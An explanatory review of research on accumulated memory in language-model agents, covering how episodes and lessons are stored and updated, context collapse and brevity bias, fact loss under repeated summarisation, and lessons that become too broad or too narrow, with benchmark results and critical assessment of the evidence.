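# Self-reinforcing errors and entrenched habits in accumulated agent memory

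## How an agent accumulates memory and how its value is measured

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the model picks an action (a typed command, a click, or a call to another program) and reads the result. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it works, so the model alone carries nothing over from one task to the next. Agent memory is text or records that the agent keeps between tasks and reads in later ones. Researchers call the model that runs the agent its backbone. Because the backbone stays the same across tasks, any lasting gain or loss in performance has to come from the stored memory and how the agent uses it.

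*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) illustrates the value of memory with a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, the assistant keeps rereading the same introductory file and retries a fix that already crashed the build. Even a modest store of notes helps it avoid repeating failed attempts. The prospect of improving agents without retraining has attracted many researchers, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of papers on memory in 2025 alone. A memory can also become less useful as it grows, so it matters how the agent adds to it and what researchers compare it with.

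### Three tasks in a kitchen

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) includes a hypothetical example, set in a simulated household, that no agent ran. A shortened version of it shows the whole cycle.

The agent's first task is to heat a tomato and put it on the dining table. It finds nothing useful in its memory. It types the command to heat the tomato in the microwave without first picking the tomato up, and nothing happens, because the simulated microwave works only on an object the agent is holding. The attempt fails, and the agent records the task, its actions, what it observed and the failure.

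The next task is to heat a potato and put it on the same table. The agent retrieves the tomato record because the two task descriptions are alike. This time it puts the potato on the table before heating it. That fails too, and a second record goes into the store.

The third task concerns an egg. The agent retrieves both failures, and before it acts, a model reads them and writes two rules: hold the object before heating it, and heat it before placing it. The agent walks to the countertop, takes the egg, goes to the microwave, heats the egg, goes to the table and puts it down. It succeeds in six commands, and the attempt becomes a third record.

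The designer decides what happens to the two rules after the task. Wang and colleagues discard them and write new ones for the next task, but many other systems keep such rules.

### Episodes, lessons and the two stores

The three records are episodes, which many papers call trajectories. An episode is the raw record of one attempted task, with its actions, observations and outcome. The two rules are lessons, which many papers call abstractions. A lesson is a rule, summary, workflow or strategy that a model has written from one or more episodes. Consolidation is the step in which a model turns episodes, often together with older lessons, into new or revised lessons.

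An episode records what happened, even if the attempt was foolish. A lesson is a claim about what will work next time, and the model that wrote it had to guess which details mattered. Du gives a harmless example in which a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses the three corrections into a standing note that this user wants the day before the month. The note is shorter than the three conversations and easier to apply, but if the user only wanted that format in letters to one client, the agent can't discover this from the note alone.

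Designers accept that risk because episodes accumulate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sharply criticize stored lessons in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, but they also argue that raw histories cannot be the long-term solution, because these histories grow without limit and are hard to recombine for new problems.

Wang and colleagues write the two stores as follows. Let *k* number the tasks. The episode store *M* gains one entry per task:

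*M*(*k*+1) = *M*(*k*) ∪ {(task *k*, episode *k*, outcome *k*)}

The sign ∪ means that the new entry joins what is already there. The outcome has its own place in the entry because agents often search by it, for example for successes only. The lesson store *S* changes in a less orderly way:

*S*(*k*+1) = *U*(*S*(*k*), *A*(*k*); *M*(*k*+1))

*A*(*k*) stands for the new candidate lessons and *U* for the update rule. The term after the semicolon stands for the episodes that *U* may use as evidence. After the egg, *M* holds three entries. *S* holds two rules if the agent keeps its lessons and is empty otherwise.

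Nearly all disputes about agent memory concern the update rule, *U*. The mildest rule appends new lessons and leaves old ones unchanged. An editing rule lets a model reword an entry in place, so the old wording is lost. Merging combines several entries into one, and deleting removes an entry. Appending and deleting leave the wording of every remaining entry unchanged. Editing and merging replace older text with new model-written text, and the next update starts from that. Some systems combine these operations implicitly. In their ScienceWorld experiments, Zhang and colleagues capped the number of entries and dropped the oldest first, so once the store was full, every addition also deleted an entry.

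It also matters whether the episodes survive, because as long as *M* is intact, a model can use the evidence to rewrite a bad lesson. Zhang and colleagues tested three agents. The first had to consolidate in every round and kept no episodes between rounds. The second could choose at each step whether to retain an episode, delete an entry or consolidate. The third could only retain and delete episodes. The first agent had to revise its lessons using only the lessons themselves and the latest few examples.

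### Where the loop closes

When task *k* arrives, the agent selects material from *M*(*k*) and *S*(*k*) and gives it to the backbone along with the task. This material influences the actions that make up the episode. The episode enters *M*(*k*+1), and a later consolidation may turn it into a lesson, which then influences further actions. If the agent in the kitchen keeps the rule about heating before placing, every later heating episode will show it heating before placing, and a model that reads those episodes will treat them as ample confirmation of the rule. The rule is right in this case, but the confirmation would look much the same for a rule that was merely harmless or slightly wasteful.

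The agent's own memory helps produce its experience, so that experience isn't an independent sample of the world. Du concludes that a single bad entry can pollute the memory store for many steps.

This feedback makes memory designs hard to compare. By task 300, two agents with different designs will have lived through different episodes, so researchers can't tell whether the worse one wrote poor lessons or had poorer experiences to write about. Researchers avoid this problem by giving every memory method the same material. Zhang and colleagues do this in many of their experiments, using either episodes recorded in advance or correct solutions. Any difference must then come from the writing, but the experiment leaves out the feedback. In their other runs, and in all of Wang and colleagues' training, the agent learns from its own attempts, so the feedback remains. A decline in these cases could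 come from the agent having worse and worse experiences, which isn't possible when the material is fixed.

### The test environments

Most of the experiments take place in five simulated environments. One of them, ARC-AGI, is a family of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Zhang and colleagues built their own version, ARC-AGI Stream, by combining six ways of selecting objects in a grid (such as by colour, size or position inside a frame) with seven operations on them, so they know exactly which puzzles belong together.

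| Environment | What the agent does | What counts as success | Test tasks in Zhang and colleagues | Test tasks in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operates simulated apps through their programming interfaces | All of the task's automatic checks pass | 100 | not in the main comparison |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores by typed command | Goal reached within 50 steps | 48 | 134 |
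| WebShop | Finds and buys a product that fits an instruction | Purchase matches the instruction in full; a partial match earns a partial score | 50 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld | Carries out simple school experiments, such as boiling a substance or testing conductivity | Experiment completed; some results also give partial credit | 44 | 60 |
| ARC-AGI Stream | Writes a short program that turns input grids into output grids | Program gives the right output grids | 50 | not used |

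These test sets are small, so scores can vary considerably by chance. In a set of 48 episodes, a single episode changes the score by about two percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues ran the ALFWorld test four times with GPT-5.4-mini and no memory, the score averaged 52% with a standard deviation of almost 7 points. A five-point gap in a single run on such a set is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, since each team draws its own subset of tasks and writes its own instructions for the agent.

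### Telling a bad memory from a hard task

A low score with memory may mean that the memory is bad, the task is hard, or the backbone model is weak. A no-memory baseline, which is the same agent on the same tasks without stored memory, controls for the last two. Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, a method that distils reusable workflows from past episodes, on AppWorld with several backbones. GPT-5-mini scored 14% without memory and 19% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% in both conditions. Memory may therefore have helped GPT-5-mini despite its low score, but it did not improve Claude Haiku 4.5's result.

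Beating the baseline is an undemanding test, however, because almost any record of past successes might help. A stricter comparison therefore gives the agent the raw episodes that a model used to write the lessons, but not the lessons themselves. On ALFWorld, again over four repeats with GPT-5.4-mini, Agent Workflow Memory raised success from 52% to 69%, but the episodes alone raised it to 91%. The lessons failed to carry over much of the useful information in the episodes. Lessons did better on AppWorld, where ACE, a method that maintains a growing playbook of instructions, brought Claude Haiku 4.5 to 74%, compared with 70% for the best selection of episodes.

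The "raw" episodes behind these figures were summarised logs, and on AppWorld a model had written a prose summary of each attempt. But no model had merged several attempts into one text, which is the step suspected of causing the problem. Zhang and colleagues also give the model every stored entry at test time instead of searching for relevant ones, so a poor result in their tables reflects what the memory contains or how the backbone uses it, not a faulty search. Wang and colleagues do search, usually for the five most similar past tasks, so the quality of the store and the quality of the search are harder to separate in their results.

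Comparing a fixed memory with a streamed one helps isolate the effect of repeated updating. For the fixed memory, a model writes the lessons once, from the whole pool of episodes, and they stay unchanged. In streaming consolidation, the model updates the lessons repeatedly as the same episodes arrive in batches. The evidence is identical in both, so if the streamed memory turns out worse, the tasks and episodes can't be the cause. I don't think the comparison is perfectly clean, because a model working in a single pass rewrites less often and also sees all the episodes together, which makes it easier to notice that two of them are related.

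To measure how well a memory helps with new tasks, researchers can freeze it and test the agent on held-out tasks, which played no part in building the memory. The agent may read a frozen memory but not write to it. Without the freeze, the agent would keep learning during the test, and its score would depend on the order of the questions. Wang and colleagues let each agent work through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, they freeze the memory, run the whole held-out set and keep the test records out of all later updates. Overlap between training and test tasks is easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues found 13 of their WebShop training sessions inside the range from which they drew test sessions, and excluded them. In some experiments, they deliberately test an agent on the same puzzles that its memory came from. A good score on those puzzles shows little about transfer to new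 ones, but a bad score is strong evidence against the memory.

### Why the final score is not enough

All these comparisons can still mislead if researchers make them only once, at the end. Zhang and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent full control over its own memory on ARC-AGI Stream and tested it at intervals on 50 puzzles. With GLM 5.2 as the backbone, the agent solved 11 puzzles without memory, 22 after 64 steps of consolidation and 11 after 400. A researcher who tested only once could conclude that memory doubled the score or that it made no difference, depending on whether the test came after step 64 or step 400. The distinction affects the remedy, because a memory that never helped needs better content from the start, whereas one that stopped helping once held something worth protecting.

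A smaller problem with testing at intervals is that the peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so it tends to overstate both the memory's benefit and the decline that follows. With GPT-5.5, the same agent went from 39 puzzles without memory to a peak of 40, a difference that could easily be luck. The 11 puzzles that GLM 5.2 gained and then lost are much harder to explain that way, because repeated runs with GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI Stream mostly varied by two or three puzzles.

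## Loss of detail when the whole memory is rewritten

When a model rewrites the whole memory instead of appending to it, good entries can be lost, because any detail the model fails to copy into the new version disappears. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named two forms of this loss in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Brevity bias is the tendency of repeated text optimisation to end in short, generic instructions. Context collapse is the sudden loss of most of a memory's content when a model rewrites it in full. They designed ACE, the playbook method, to avoid both.

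### Brevity bias

The evidence for brevity bias comes from a neighbouring field, the automatic search for good prompts. In *The Prompt Alchemist*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied prompts for generating software tests with a language model. The search starts with a few seed prompts. A model writes tests with each prompt, and a script scores the tests, for instance by line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. The search keeps the best prompts, a model writes new ones based on them, and the cycle repeats. In OPRO, one of the methods they examined, the model is told only to write an instruction that differs from all the earlier ones and scores higher.

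The prompts OPRO produced hardly differed. The four that Gao and colleagues print all begin with "Create unit tests to" and continue with some paraphrase of checking that the methods work. None mentions a particular kind of class or a mistake to avoid.

The tests also kept their old faults. One Java method in the study copies part of a time series and raises an error if the end position is before the start. Under the seed prompt, the model wrote a test that copied an empty series from position 0 to position −1. The test did not handle the error, so it crashed. Under the optimised prompt, the model wrote the same test with a different name for the series, and it crashed in the same way.

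Gao and colleagues blame the search procedure, which derives new prompts from old ones without using the recurring errors. The model receives information about which prompts scored well but not about what went wrong, so it can change little except the wording. Such a search may also disfavor specific advice, since a warning about end positions helps with only a few methods and barely changes the average score.

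The term "brevity bias" comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues, and it is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. Gao and colleagues complain of low diversity. Their four printed prompts are about equally short, so they show that the search stayed generic, which is a weaker finding than showing that a detailed text shrank. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also point to GEPA, a prompt optimiser whose developers present short prompts as a strength.

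The ACE paper's own comparisons suggest that how much brevity hurts accuracy depends heavily on the task. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 75.2% unaided, 76.4% with GEPA's shorter prompt and 90.2% with ACE's longer playbook. On a benchmark that involves turning questions into database queries, the corresponding scores were 47.8%, 52.2% and 52.9%, and GEPA did better than ACE on the moderate and challenging questions. The two methods differ in much besides length, so brevity alone may not explain the gap in diagnosis.

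### Context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed context collapse in a method that Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025). The agent's memory is a single document, the cheatsheet, which holds strategies and code snippets. The agent reads the cheatsheet and attempts a new task. A model then uses the old cheatsheet, the task and the agent's output to write a complete new cheatsheet, which replaces the old one. The method doesn't need the right answer, so it works almost anywhere. The collapse occurred in this cumulative version of the method. Another version writes its summary from retrieved examples.

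In this version, the update rule *U* returns a lesson store *S*(*k*+1) in which the model has generated every word anew. An old tip survives only if the model reproduces it after every task, so even a small rate of omission adds up. If each rewrite independently preserves a given detail with a probability of 99%, the detail survives *n* rewrites with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 55% for 60 rewrites.

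That calculation describes a gradual loss of detail. The memory can also collapse in a single rewrite, which is worse. This happens when the model summarises a long document and the summary replaces everything. The next rewrite starts from the summary, so it can't recover what the model left out.

The documented collapse happened on AppWorld. At step 60, the cheatsheet held 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the cheatsheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The agent scored 63.7% without any adaptation, so it did 3 points better with the long cheatsheet than with no notes, and 6.6 points worse with the short one.

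This is one case from one method. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that any system in which a model rewrites its entire context runs the same risk. The mechanism makes that plausible, but one case isn't enough to tell how often collapses happen or how quickly an agent rebuilds its notes afterwards. Despite the risk, Dynamic Cheatsheet beat a plain agent that keeps no notes in two of the three tests described here. With DeepSeek-V3.1 it averaged 51.9%, against 42.4% for the plain agent in the same paper. (These averages cover AppWorld's normal and challenge test sets, and combine the share of tasks completed with a stricter score that requires every task in a scenario.) With GPT-5.1, on the normal set only, it raised the average from 54.2% to 58.9%. With the weaker GPT-OSS-120B it lowered the average slightly, from 34.6% to 33.1%.

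"Context collapse" has a second meaning in this literature. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the retrieval of memories from the wrong situation, which happens when a stored fragment has lost the circumstances that show when it applies, such as the date or the people involved. A question about a revised plan may then bring up a note about the original plan, although the right note is still in the store. *RaMem* attaches times, participants and other circumstances to each memory and uses them in the search. This would not restore the lost content of a cheatsheet that has shrunk to 122 tokens. Here the term always means the sudden loss of content.

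### How ACE avoids the rewrite

ACE stores its memory as a list of separate entries, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues call bullets. Each bullet contains one strategy, fact about the domain or common mistake. It also has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked the bullet as helpful or as harmful. An update proceeds as follows:

1. The Generator, which is the agent itself, attempts a task with the playbook in view and marks the bullets that helped or misled it.
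2. The Reflector, a separate call to a model, reads the attempt and draws lessons from what went right and wrong. It may refine them over several rounds, up to five in the main experiments.
3. The Curator, another model call, turns these lessons into a few new bullets. It writes only what is new.
4. Ordinary code merges the result into the playbook. It appends bullets that have new identifiers and updates existing ones in place, for example by raising a counter.
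5. A clean-up step compares bullets by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and removes near-duplicates. This can happen after every update or only once the playbook outgrows the space available.

The fourth step is the important one because code copies text exactly, however long the playbook has become, whereas a model has to generate every word again. The Curator can still add a useless bullet, but its output never replaces the other bullets. Some detail can still be lost, because the clean-up step deletes entries and ACE merges and prunes older or less useful ones when the playbook reaches a set maximum length.

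Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this design by running ACE with and without incremental updates. In both versions, the agent built its playbook from the training tasks and then worked through AppWorld's normal test set with DeepSeek-V3.1. The plain agent completed 63.7% of tasks, ACE without incremental updates 67.3%, and full ACE 76.2%. On the stricter scenario score, the figures were 42.9%, 46.4% and 64.3%. Incremental updating therefore added 8.9 points to the task score and 17.9 to the scenario score. Elsewhere, the paper gives these differences as 11.7% and 27.8%, which are percentages of full ACE's scores.

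This comparison is better evidence against rewriting than the collapse at step 61, because the rest of the method stays the same. The version without incremental updates kept about a fifth of ACE's gain. The comparison includes scores but not playbook lengths, so it's unclear whether that version collapsed suddenly or lost its details gradually.

Part of ACE's headline lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet comes from a playbook that ACE built from the training tasks before the test. When ACE started with this playbook and kept learning during the test, it averaged 59.5% on the full AppWorld benchmark, 7.6 points above Dynamic Cheatsheet. When it started without this playbook, it averaged 56.1%, a lead of 4.2 points. Dynamic Cheatsheet did better on one of the four component scores, completing 58.9% of scenarios in the normal set, compared with 53.6% for ACE when it started with the playbook.

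Incremental updates are also faster and cheaper. On FiNER, a benchmark of labelling terms in financial documents, ACE took about an hour and a half to adapt and used $2.90 worth of tokens, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. But a long playbook makes each task more expensive, because the agent has to read it. On AppWorld, the agent took in about 366,000 tokens per task with ACE and about 172,000 without it. Much of this text is the same every time, so a provider can store the processed version and charge less for it. In a test with GPT-5.1, such caching cut the cost of input tokens by 82.6%.

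Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that designers should generally let the playbook grow, because a model can pick out what is relevant for itself. One of their side experiments gives less clear support for this. When they capped the playbook at 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens on FiNER, the scores were nearly the same (78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%). Keeping useful entries through each update seems to be what matters, and on some tasks a fairly short list can hold them all.

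The ACE paper also acknowledges that some kinds of task don't need a long context. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, concise advice on how to find and combine evidence often works better. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, one reusable rule may be enough. A short memory is a problem only if it omits details the task needs. ACE also depends on reliable feedback about which attempts succeeded.

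### How much a summary loses

Several studies from 2026 measure this loss by planting known facts in a text, having a model summarise it and checking what remains. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented pharmacological facts, each stating how strongly a compound acts on a target. With the full list in context, the model answered every test question correctly. It then compressed the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a factor of 36.7. When tested on 20 randomly chosen facts, it correctly stated 40% and replied that it didn't have the information for the other 60%.

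The 40% is surprisingly high. The facts average about 55 characters, so a 3,000-character summary has room for around 54 of them as written, less than 3% of the list. To hold 40%, or 800 facts, it would have to use fewer than four characters for each. With only 20 questions, luck could explain some of the discrepancy but hardly all of it. The experiment is good evidence that heavy compression destroys exact values, but it doesn't reliably measure how many are lost. Zahn and Chana also propose an alternative to summaries, a database that returns each fact by an exact key, so they had an interest in showing that summaries do worse.

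Their second experiment is closer to an agent's work. They scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation, each mentioned once and each contrary to common practice. One was a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3, and another was a client's veto on Redis, a popular data store. A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and a model then summarised the summary. Averaged over five runs, 91% of the decisions survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. Total compression also rose with each round, from 9-fold to 17-fold to 31-fold, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated summarising from that of heavier compression.

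The model gave no sign that these decisions were missing and confidently produced work that violated them. A direct question about a compound reveals the gap, because the model looks for a value and finds none. But a request to write networking code doesn't mention retries, so a model that has lost the unusual retry limit can use the ordinary one. Losses of this kind are more dangerous in practice because nobody thinks to ask about them.

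Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed the loss over a longer period. They use "agent aging" to mean the decline in an agent's reliability after deployment while its model weights stay fixed. Their benchmark simulates a user who talks to an assistant over 50 sessions, totaling about 122,000 tokens. In the first eight sessions, the user mentions personal facts that never change, such as a library membership number. Later sessions add similar facts about other people. After the last session, a program checks whether each of eight sampled facts is still anywhere in the memory. The table gives the average share that was missing.

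| Form of memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, rewritten after every session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Latest session word for word, older sessions folded into a summary | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Notebook of separate notes that the model adds, edits and deletes | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| All conversations word for word, with a search function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

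The first two forms had a tight word limit. The summary could use only 2% as many words as the conversations it covered, or about 1,800 words by the end, yet the model was instructed to preserve every name, number and date. The limit therefore probably explains much of the loss, and a looser one might have given a much better result. The notebook had no such limit, and the newest models lost very little from it.

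Newer models did not always produce better summaries. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more than Haiku 4.5 from both kinds of summary, and Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger model can destroy more when it takes over a memory written by another model. Results also varied widely around the averages. For GPT-6-luna's rewritten summary, the standard deviation across simulated users was 30 points.

The zeros in the last row mean that keeping the full record lost no content. The agents' accuracy on these facts still fell by 29 to 37 points between sessions 8 and 50, because the search increasingly returned the similar facts about other people.

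Zhu and colleagues traced one fact, the user's favourite cosmetics brand, through two of these memories. GPT-6-luna's summary still contained it after session 30, but the line had moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. From session 31 to session 35, every rewrite exceeded the word limit, even after a second attempt, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time. By session 35 the brand was gone because its line had been near the end of an overlong text, not because the model had left it out as unimportant.

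The other memory was a notebook that GPT-4o-mini kept. The model first recorded the user's favourite cosmetics brand as a "store", so when the agent had to name the brand, it gave a neighbour's favourite instead. Then a single update after session 24 deleted 86 notes and left 5. The agent's later answers named brands that a colleague and a former roommate liked.

This memory collapsed even though it was made of separate entries, so the list format doesn't offer much protection by itself. The notebook's update procedure let the model delete any number of notes in one step. In ACE, the Curator contributes new bullets, and code controls what happens to the old ones. A design that copies ACE's format but lets the model delete entries freely lacks ACE's most important safeguard.

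### When a lossy memory is worse than none

At step 61, the agent on AppWorld did worse with its 122-token cheatsheet than it would have done without one. An agent could in principle ignore a useless note, but *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) studied a situation in which models often fail to do so.

In one problem, the model has to find the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which is $46. During the conversation, it comes to accept the false intermediate result that the pens cost $27 and concludes that the total is $55. A short memory then carries the conversation over to a new session. In that session, the user points out where the error is without giving the right answer, and Kwon records whether the model reaches $46.

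If the memory contains only the conclusion, $55, no model can use the correction, however capable it is, because the prices and quantities needed to recalculate the total are gone. With an empty memory, models generally admitted that they couldn't answer. With the lossy memory, four of the eight models confidently repeated the wrong total. The OpenAI and Anthropic models abstained in both conditions.

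The models' caution depended on being able to decline. Kwon also made them answer through a form with a compulsory field for the value, much like the forms through which agents call other programs. They then entered the inherited wrong value in 72% to 100% of cases. They never entered it when their memory was empty, but that was almost certain to happen because the wrong value appeared nowhere in their input.

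The remedy is to keep the prices and quantities and drop the total, which the model can always recalculate. In Kwon's tests, a memory of this kind made the error correctable without using more characters. Padding the lossy memory with neutral filler to at least the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the content, not the length. With a one-line instruction to keep the source, corrections succeeded in 49% to 88% of cases when a weak model wrote the memory, and in all cases when a leading model wrote it. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents with the lossy memory took the right action after a correction at most 14% of the time, compared with 60% to 100% for agents whose memory kept the source.

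Kwon planted the errors and wrote most of the memories by hand, so these results don't show how often ordinary summaries cause such trouble. They also don't establish what went wrong on AppWorld, where the cheatsheet held advice about tasks rather than the answer to a sum. Advice that has lost its conditions could mislead an agent in a similar way, but that is conjecture. The remedy also needs a source that is short and easy to identify, such as a shopping list. An agent's lesson may instead come from several long episodes, which the designer hoped to avoid storing.

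## How lessons become too broad or too narrow

A useful lesson includes both what to do and when to do it. If the model that writes the lesson gets the "when" wrong, the agent may apply good advice to tasks it doesn't suit, or fail to apply it where it would help. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The model may merge episodes of different kinds before it writes the lesson, leave out the conditions under which the lesson holds, or fit the lesson too closely to the few cases it has seen. They print many of the lessons their agents stored, so readers can see each fault in the text.

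### Merging tasks of different kinds

Merging is easy to spot in ARC-AGI Stream because the researchers know which of six selection rules each puzzle uses. In one run, GPT-5.4 received puzzles one at a time, each with a correct solution program, and had to write a lesson from each puzzle immediately. One puzzle required the solver to keep the objects inside a rectangular frame and erase the rest. The lesson starts with that rule, but then adds a step in which the solver looks for an object outside the frame with the same shape as one inside, and marks the centre of the inside object in the outside object's colour. No puzzle in the set works like this. The shape comparison belongs to puzzles about finding the most common shape, and Zhang and colleagues trace the coloured mark to puzzles in which a corner cell determines whether anything changes.

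Merging can also leave a memory with only one kind of lesson. GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 puzzles that covered all six rules, updating its memory after each puzzle. After these 190 updates, the memory held a single lesson. It begins "Extract connected objects, choose the largest as a frame", and the remaining steps are to erase everything outside the frame and hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, its program solved all ten test grids. With memory, its program solved none of them, because it treated the object it should have erased as a frame, found nothing strictly inside it and returned an empty grid.

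On ALFWorld, the household simulation, a single update removed most of the benefit of memory. GPT-5-nano turned 50 stored lessons into one entry that recommends the same "repeatable loop" for moving, cleaning, heating, cooling and examining objects. With Qwen3.5-27B as the backbone, the agent completed 37 of 48 tasks just before this update and 24 just after it, compared with 19 without memory. The new entry was 4% as long as the old memory, so lost detail probably caused some of the drop.

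It's harder to say how common merging is. Zhang and colleagues counted the memory actions that combined episodes from two or more puzzle types, and report that the model did this routinely when it had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step. They also report an average of 1.20 "fused" types when consolidation was forced and 1.06 when it was optional, but they don't define the measure. If it is the number of types behind each consolidation, at most a fifth of the forced consolidations mixed types.

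When the model could keep raw episodes instead, it took 71 steps, or 568 puzzles, to hold examples of all six types. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can tell the types apart and that forced consolidation overrides this ability. The evidence does not fully support the claim that the model can tell the types apart, since keeping an example of every type is easier than writing a correct lesson for each.

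Letting the model wait to consolidate did not reliably improve the scores either. Over ten runs with eight puzzles per update, the agent averaged 39.8% after 400 puzzles when the model could choose whether to consolidate and 47.8% when it had to. The model had needed 568 puzzles to collect all six types, and these runs ended before that point, so waiting might still help later.

A more direct remedy is to sort the episodes by task type first. On ALFWorld, lessons written separately for each type worked better than those written from all types together. But someone must know the types in advance, which is easy in a benchmark and often difficult elsewhere. Larger batches may help the model find the types itself. With forced consolidation of 32 puzzles at a time, the agent reached 59.0% after 400 puzzles, compared with 47.8% for batches of eight. After 200 puzzles, however, the larger batches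 had no advantage (50.4% against 52.6%). Larger batches also mean fewer rewrites, so better grouping may not explain the whole gain.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

A model can group its episodes correctly and still write a lesson that is too broad. ALFWorld includes tasks such as putting a plate on a table and putting a clean plate on a table. In both, the agent must find the plate and carry it to the table, but in the second it must also wash the plate in the sink on the way. Suppose the memory contains the correct rule "if the task is only to move an object, take it straight to its destination". If a later rewrite drops the condition, the agent will put a dirty plate on the table in the second task and fail.

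One ALFWorld memory contained two identical copies of a rule for handling any single object inside a container. In shortened form, the rule was roughly that the agent should open the container, take the object, "move directly to the destination surface, and place the object there". It didn't mention cleaning, heating or cooling.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of interference by having GPT-5-nano build a memory from pick-and-place episodes alone. They copied the memory after 1, 20, 50 and 100 updates and tested how each copy affected tasks that also involve cleaning. The more often the model had consolidated the pick-and-place episodes, the more the memory interfered with the cleaning tasks, even though none of the episodes were bad.

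In another ALFWorld run, a lesson lost its condition over time. After 20 updates, the memory mentioned the desk lamp for tasks that require the agent to examine an object under a light. After 200 updates, 21 of its 38 entries included the instruction "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching", though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involve the lamp. The memory had also lost the useful tip that the agent can cool or clean an object while holding it, without putting it in the fridge or sink.

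Repeated editing can also remove a rule's content along with its conditions. In the ExpeL method, a model edits and votes on the rules in a list. One run began with specific advice for tasks such as "look at X using Y", which was to find both objects and then try the direct interaction between them. By the end, the same place in the list contained the advice to "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which hardly helps an agent choose between two actions.

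The rule's score nevertheless rose from 28 votes to 99, because each edit added a vote and none reset the total. Most of these votes belonged to earlier versions of the rule. A designer who kept the highest-scoring rules would have kept this one first. Resetting the votes whenever an edit changes the rule's meaning would prevent that, although a person or a model would have to decide when the meaning had changed.

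Stating when a lesson applies doesn't always prevent misuse, either. After GPT-5.4 had worked through 250 puzzles of all six types, its memory held two lessons, both about keeping the objects with the most common shape. Zhang and colleagues print one of them, which correctly describes its own puzzle type and clearly states when to use it. The model still applied that lesson to a puzzle about keeping the largest object. It wrote nearly the same program as it had without memory, but this one selected objects by shape instead of size, and the model's score fell from 10 test grids to 2. The model may have used the lesson because its memory held no better one.

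Stopping conditions also matter. On WebShop, the shopping simulation, a workflow for paging through results didn't specify when to stop, so agents using it got stuck in endless loops.

To see how interference builds up, Zhang and colleagues ran an agent through 15 ScienceWorld tasks in sequence. They compared memories built only from the current task with a cumulative memory built from all the tasks so far. The cumulative memory gave worse results. A model that judged the entries rated them overgeneral about 5 times as often in the cumulative memory, and useless about 20 times as often. One overgeneral entry was a recommendation to use a lighter, a fire source or an oven to change the state of a substance, which is poor advice when the task is to freeze it.

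The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Zhang and colleagues report a performance gap of 203 points but don't state the scale. ScienceWorld scores each task out of 100, so 203 is too large to be an ordinary difference between average scores. It could be a total over the 15 tasks, which would make the average gap about 13.5 points per task, but that is a guess.

The labels are also rough. The judge labelled the claim that focusing on the target substance "should be" necessary to change its state as overgeneral, but labelled the same claim as useless when it said "may be". This makes the boundary between the two categories unreliable, along with the separate ratios of 5 and 20. The judge also relabelled the whole memory store after every task, and the plots show running totals, so a bad entry that stayed in the store may have been counted several times.

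### Lessons that fit only a few cases

Other lessons are too narrow because the model includes accidental details of an episode in the rule. In an ALFWorld run with ACE, the playbook method, one lesson for heating tasks is to put the hot mug into the cabinet as soon as it is ready. The mug and the cabinet come from one episode, while other heating tasks involve different objects and end at a countertop, a shelf or the fridge. A ScienceWorld lesson about testing whether materials conduct electricity is written for "unknown substance B", although the same procedure would work for any unknown substance.

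Specific memories can be useful. A raw episode is as specific as a memory can be, and on ALFWorld, episodes raised success far more than the lessons of Agent Workflow Memory did. A likely reason is that an episode shows how an attempt unfolded and which objects happened to be there. If the episode involved a mug, the agent can follow the same steps with a plate. This is harder when a lesson includes the mug in a rule, because the agent can't tell whether the mug matters.

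Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly giving a model ARC-AGI puzzles that all required the same strategy. As the updates continued, the model's performance stayed stable on exact repeats of these puzzles but collapsed on simple variations that required the same strategy.

A model can also keep rewriting a lesson to fit new cases until it no longer covers old ones. Zhang and colleagues followed one lesson, about keeping the objects inside a frame, during a run of 200 puzzles. The original version added that the solver sometimes has to mirror these objects. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the last version replaced recolouring with moving the objects by a fixed distance. All three operations occur in ARC-AGI Stream, so the solver needs a list of possible operations rather than only the latest one.

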